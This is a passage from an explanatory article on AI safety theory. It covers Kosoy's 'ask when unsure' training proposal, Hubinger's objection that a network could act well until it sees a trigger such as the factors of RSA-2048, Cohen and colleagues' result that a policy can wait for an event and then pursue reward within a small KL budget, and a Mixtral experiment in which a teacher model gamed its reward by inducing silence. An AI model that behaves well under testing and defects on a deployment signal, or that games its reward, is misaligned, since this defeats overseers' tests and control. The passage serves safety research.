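Kosoy also proposed training a single network to recognise when it should ask, using many varied, randomly generated artificial environments, with simple ones more common. The true probabilities in these environments are known, so developers can penalise the network for overstating any of them. In her sketch, asking scores 0 and a prediction scores 1 − (1 − δ)r, where δ is a small number and r is essentially the largest ratio of a predicted probability to the true one. If δ is 0.1, a perfect prediction scores 0.1, and a prediction that overstates any outcome's probability by more than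 about 11 per cent scores lower than asking. Pretraining on human text can't use this score, because nobody knows the true probabilities for such text.

Developers could also compare the network's score with the theoretical optimum, which Kosoy thinks would provide a lot of evidence about safety. They can't make this comparison for a language model because the lowest achievable loss is uncertain. Kosoy added that her particular formula was probably not quite right.

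Hubinger answered that a high score would not show that the network aims at a high score. The network might behave well until it saw something that training could not contain, such as the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had factored. Kosoy replied that developers need only make failure very unlikely, and that testing a system in n simulated deployments reduces the chance of failure to roughly 1/n. A one-in-a-million standard would therefore take about a million simulated deployments. Hubinger accepted that this might work against random failures, but not against failures triggered by a particular signal.

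Kosoy replied that there would be no sign if the real world were like another draw from the same collection of environments. Hubinger thought that any system good enough to compete commercially would be able to tell the difference, for example from text on the internet. They eventually agreed that the difficulty lay in realizability, which Cohen's theorem also assumes. Hubinger seriously questioned whether it could apply in practice.

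### A small KL budget can allow very different behaviour

A probability too small to matter in pretraining can become important if developers later fine-tune the model by reinforcement learning. They commonly reward certain outputs while penalising the new model for moving away from the pretrained one, using the KL divergence in its stricter direction, from the new model to the pretrained one.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the standard result for this kind of training. The best policy multiplies the pretrained probability of each output by e^(R/β), where R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If β is 0.05, the odds of an output with a reward of 1 against one with a reward of 0 grow by a factor of 485 million. An output with a pretrained probability of one in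 a million would then occur more than 99 per cent of the time if nothing else earned any reward.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a limit on this KL divergence need not keep the fine-tuned model close to the people whom the pretrained model imitates. Suppose people never take a certain action, and the pretrained model gives it a probability of 0.1 per cent. The pretrained model's reducible loss is only 0.001 nats. A policy identical to the pretrained model has zero KL divergence from it, but infinite KL divergence from the people.

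Their main theorem concerns an imitator that uses Solomonoff induction. Any hypothesis about the demonstrator can be altered by adding code that makes it pursue reward once a certain event has happened. Until that event happens, the altered hypothesis predicts exactly as well as the original, so the ratio of its weight to the original's stays fixed, at one half for each added bit multiplied together. According to the proof, a policy that waits for the event and then pursues reward has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 0.69 nats per added bit, or 69 nats for 100 bits. The code has to describe the event, the reward and how close to the maximum the policy should get, but its length doesn't grow with how long the policy acts.

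More training data hardly helps. The data can rule out only events that have already happened, and there is always a simplest event that hasn't. As the data grows, the complexity of that event increases more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

One experiment tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. A fine-tuned copy acted as a teacher and earned reward when the student, the original model, replied in positive language. The experiment limited the teacher's KL divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation, instead of penalizing it. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The teacher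 used much of the 20 nats to establish the silence in the first few turns, and staying silent after that added almost no KL divergence.

A budget of 20 nats is only 0.08 nats per token of conversation. The silence was at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same total budget, where the budget per token was smaller. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total KL divergence rather than the average per token. They also note that e¹⁰ is about 22,000, and that it seems implausible for even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations to go this way.

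The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory. Mixtral isn't an ideal Bayesian predictor, and silence is a simple behaviour for reasons unrelated to how much reward it earns. The researchers say that current systems are too weak to show the predicted failure precisely.

Cohen and colleagues propose measuring the KL divergence from a cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any of its leading hypotheses gives it. If the true demonstrator is one of those hypotheses, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does, so any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is also within that budget of the demonstrator. The policy must sometimes refuse to act and ask for help, and the restriction may prevent it from reaching its full ability. Nobody has found a practical way to approximate the cautious imitator with neural networks.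 Cohen and colleagues think a group of separately trained models might be a step towards one, but where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to endorse this without a strong argument that the group covers every hypothesis that matters.
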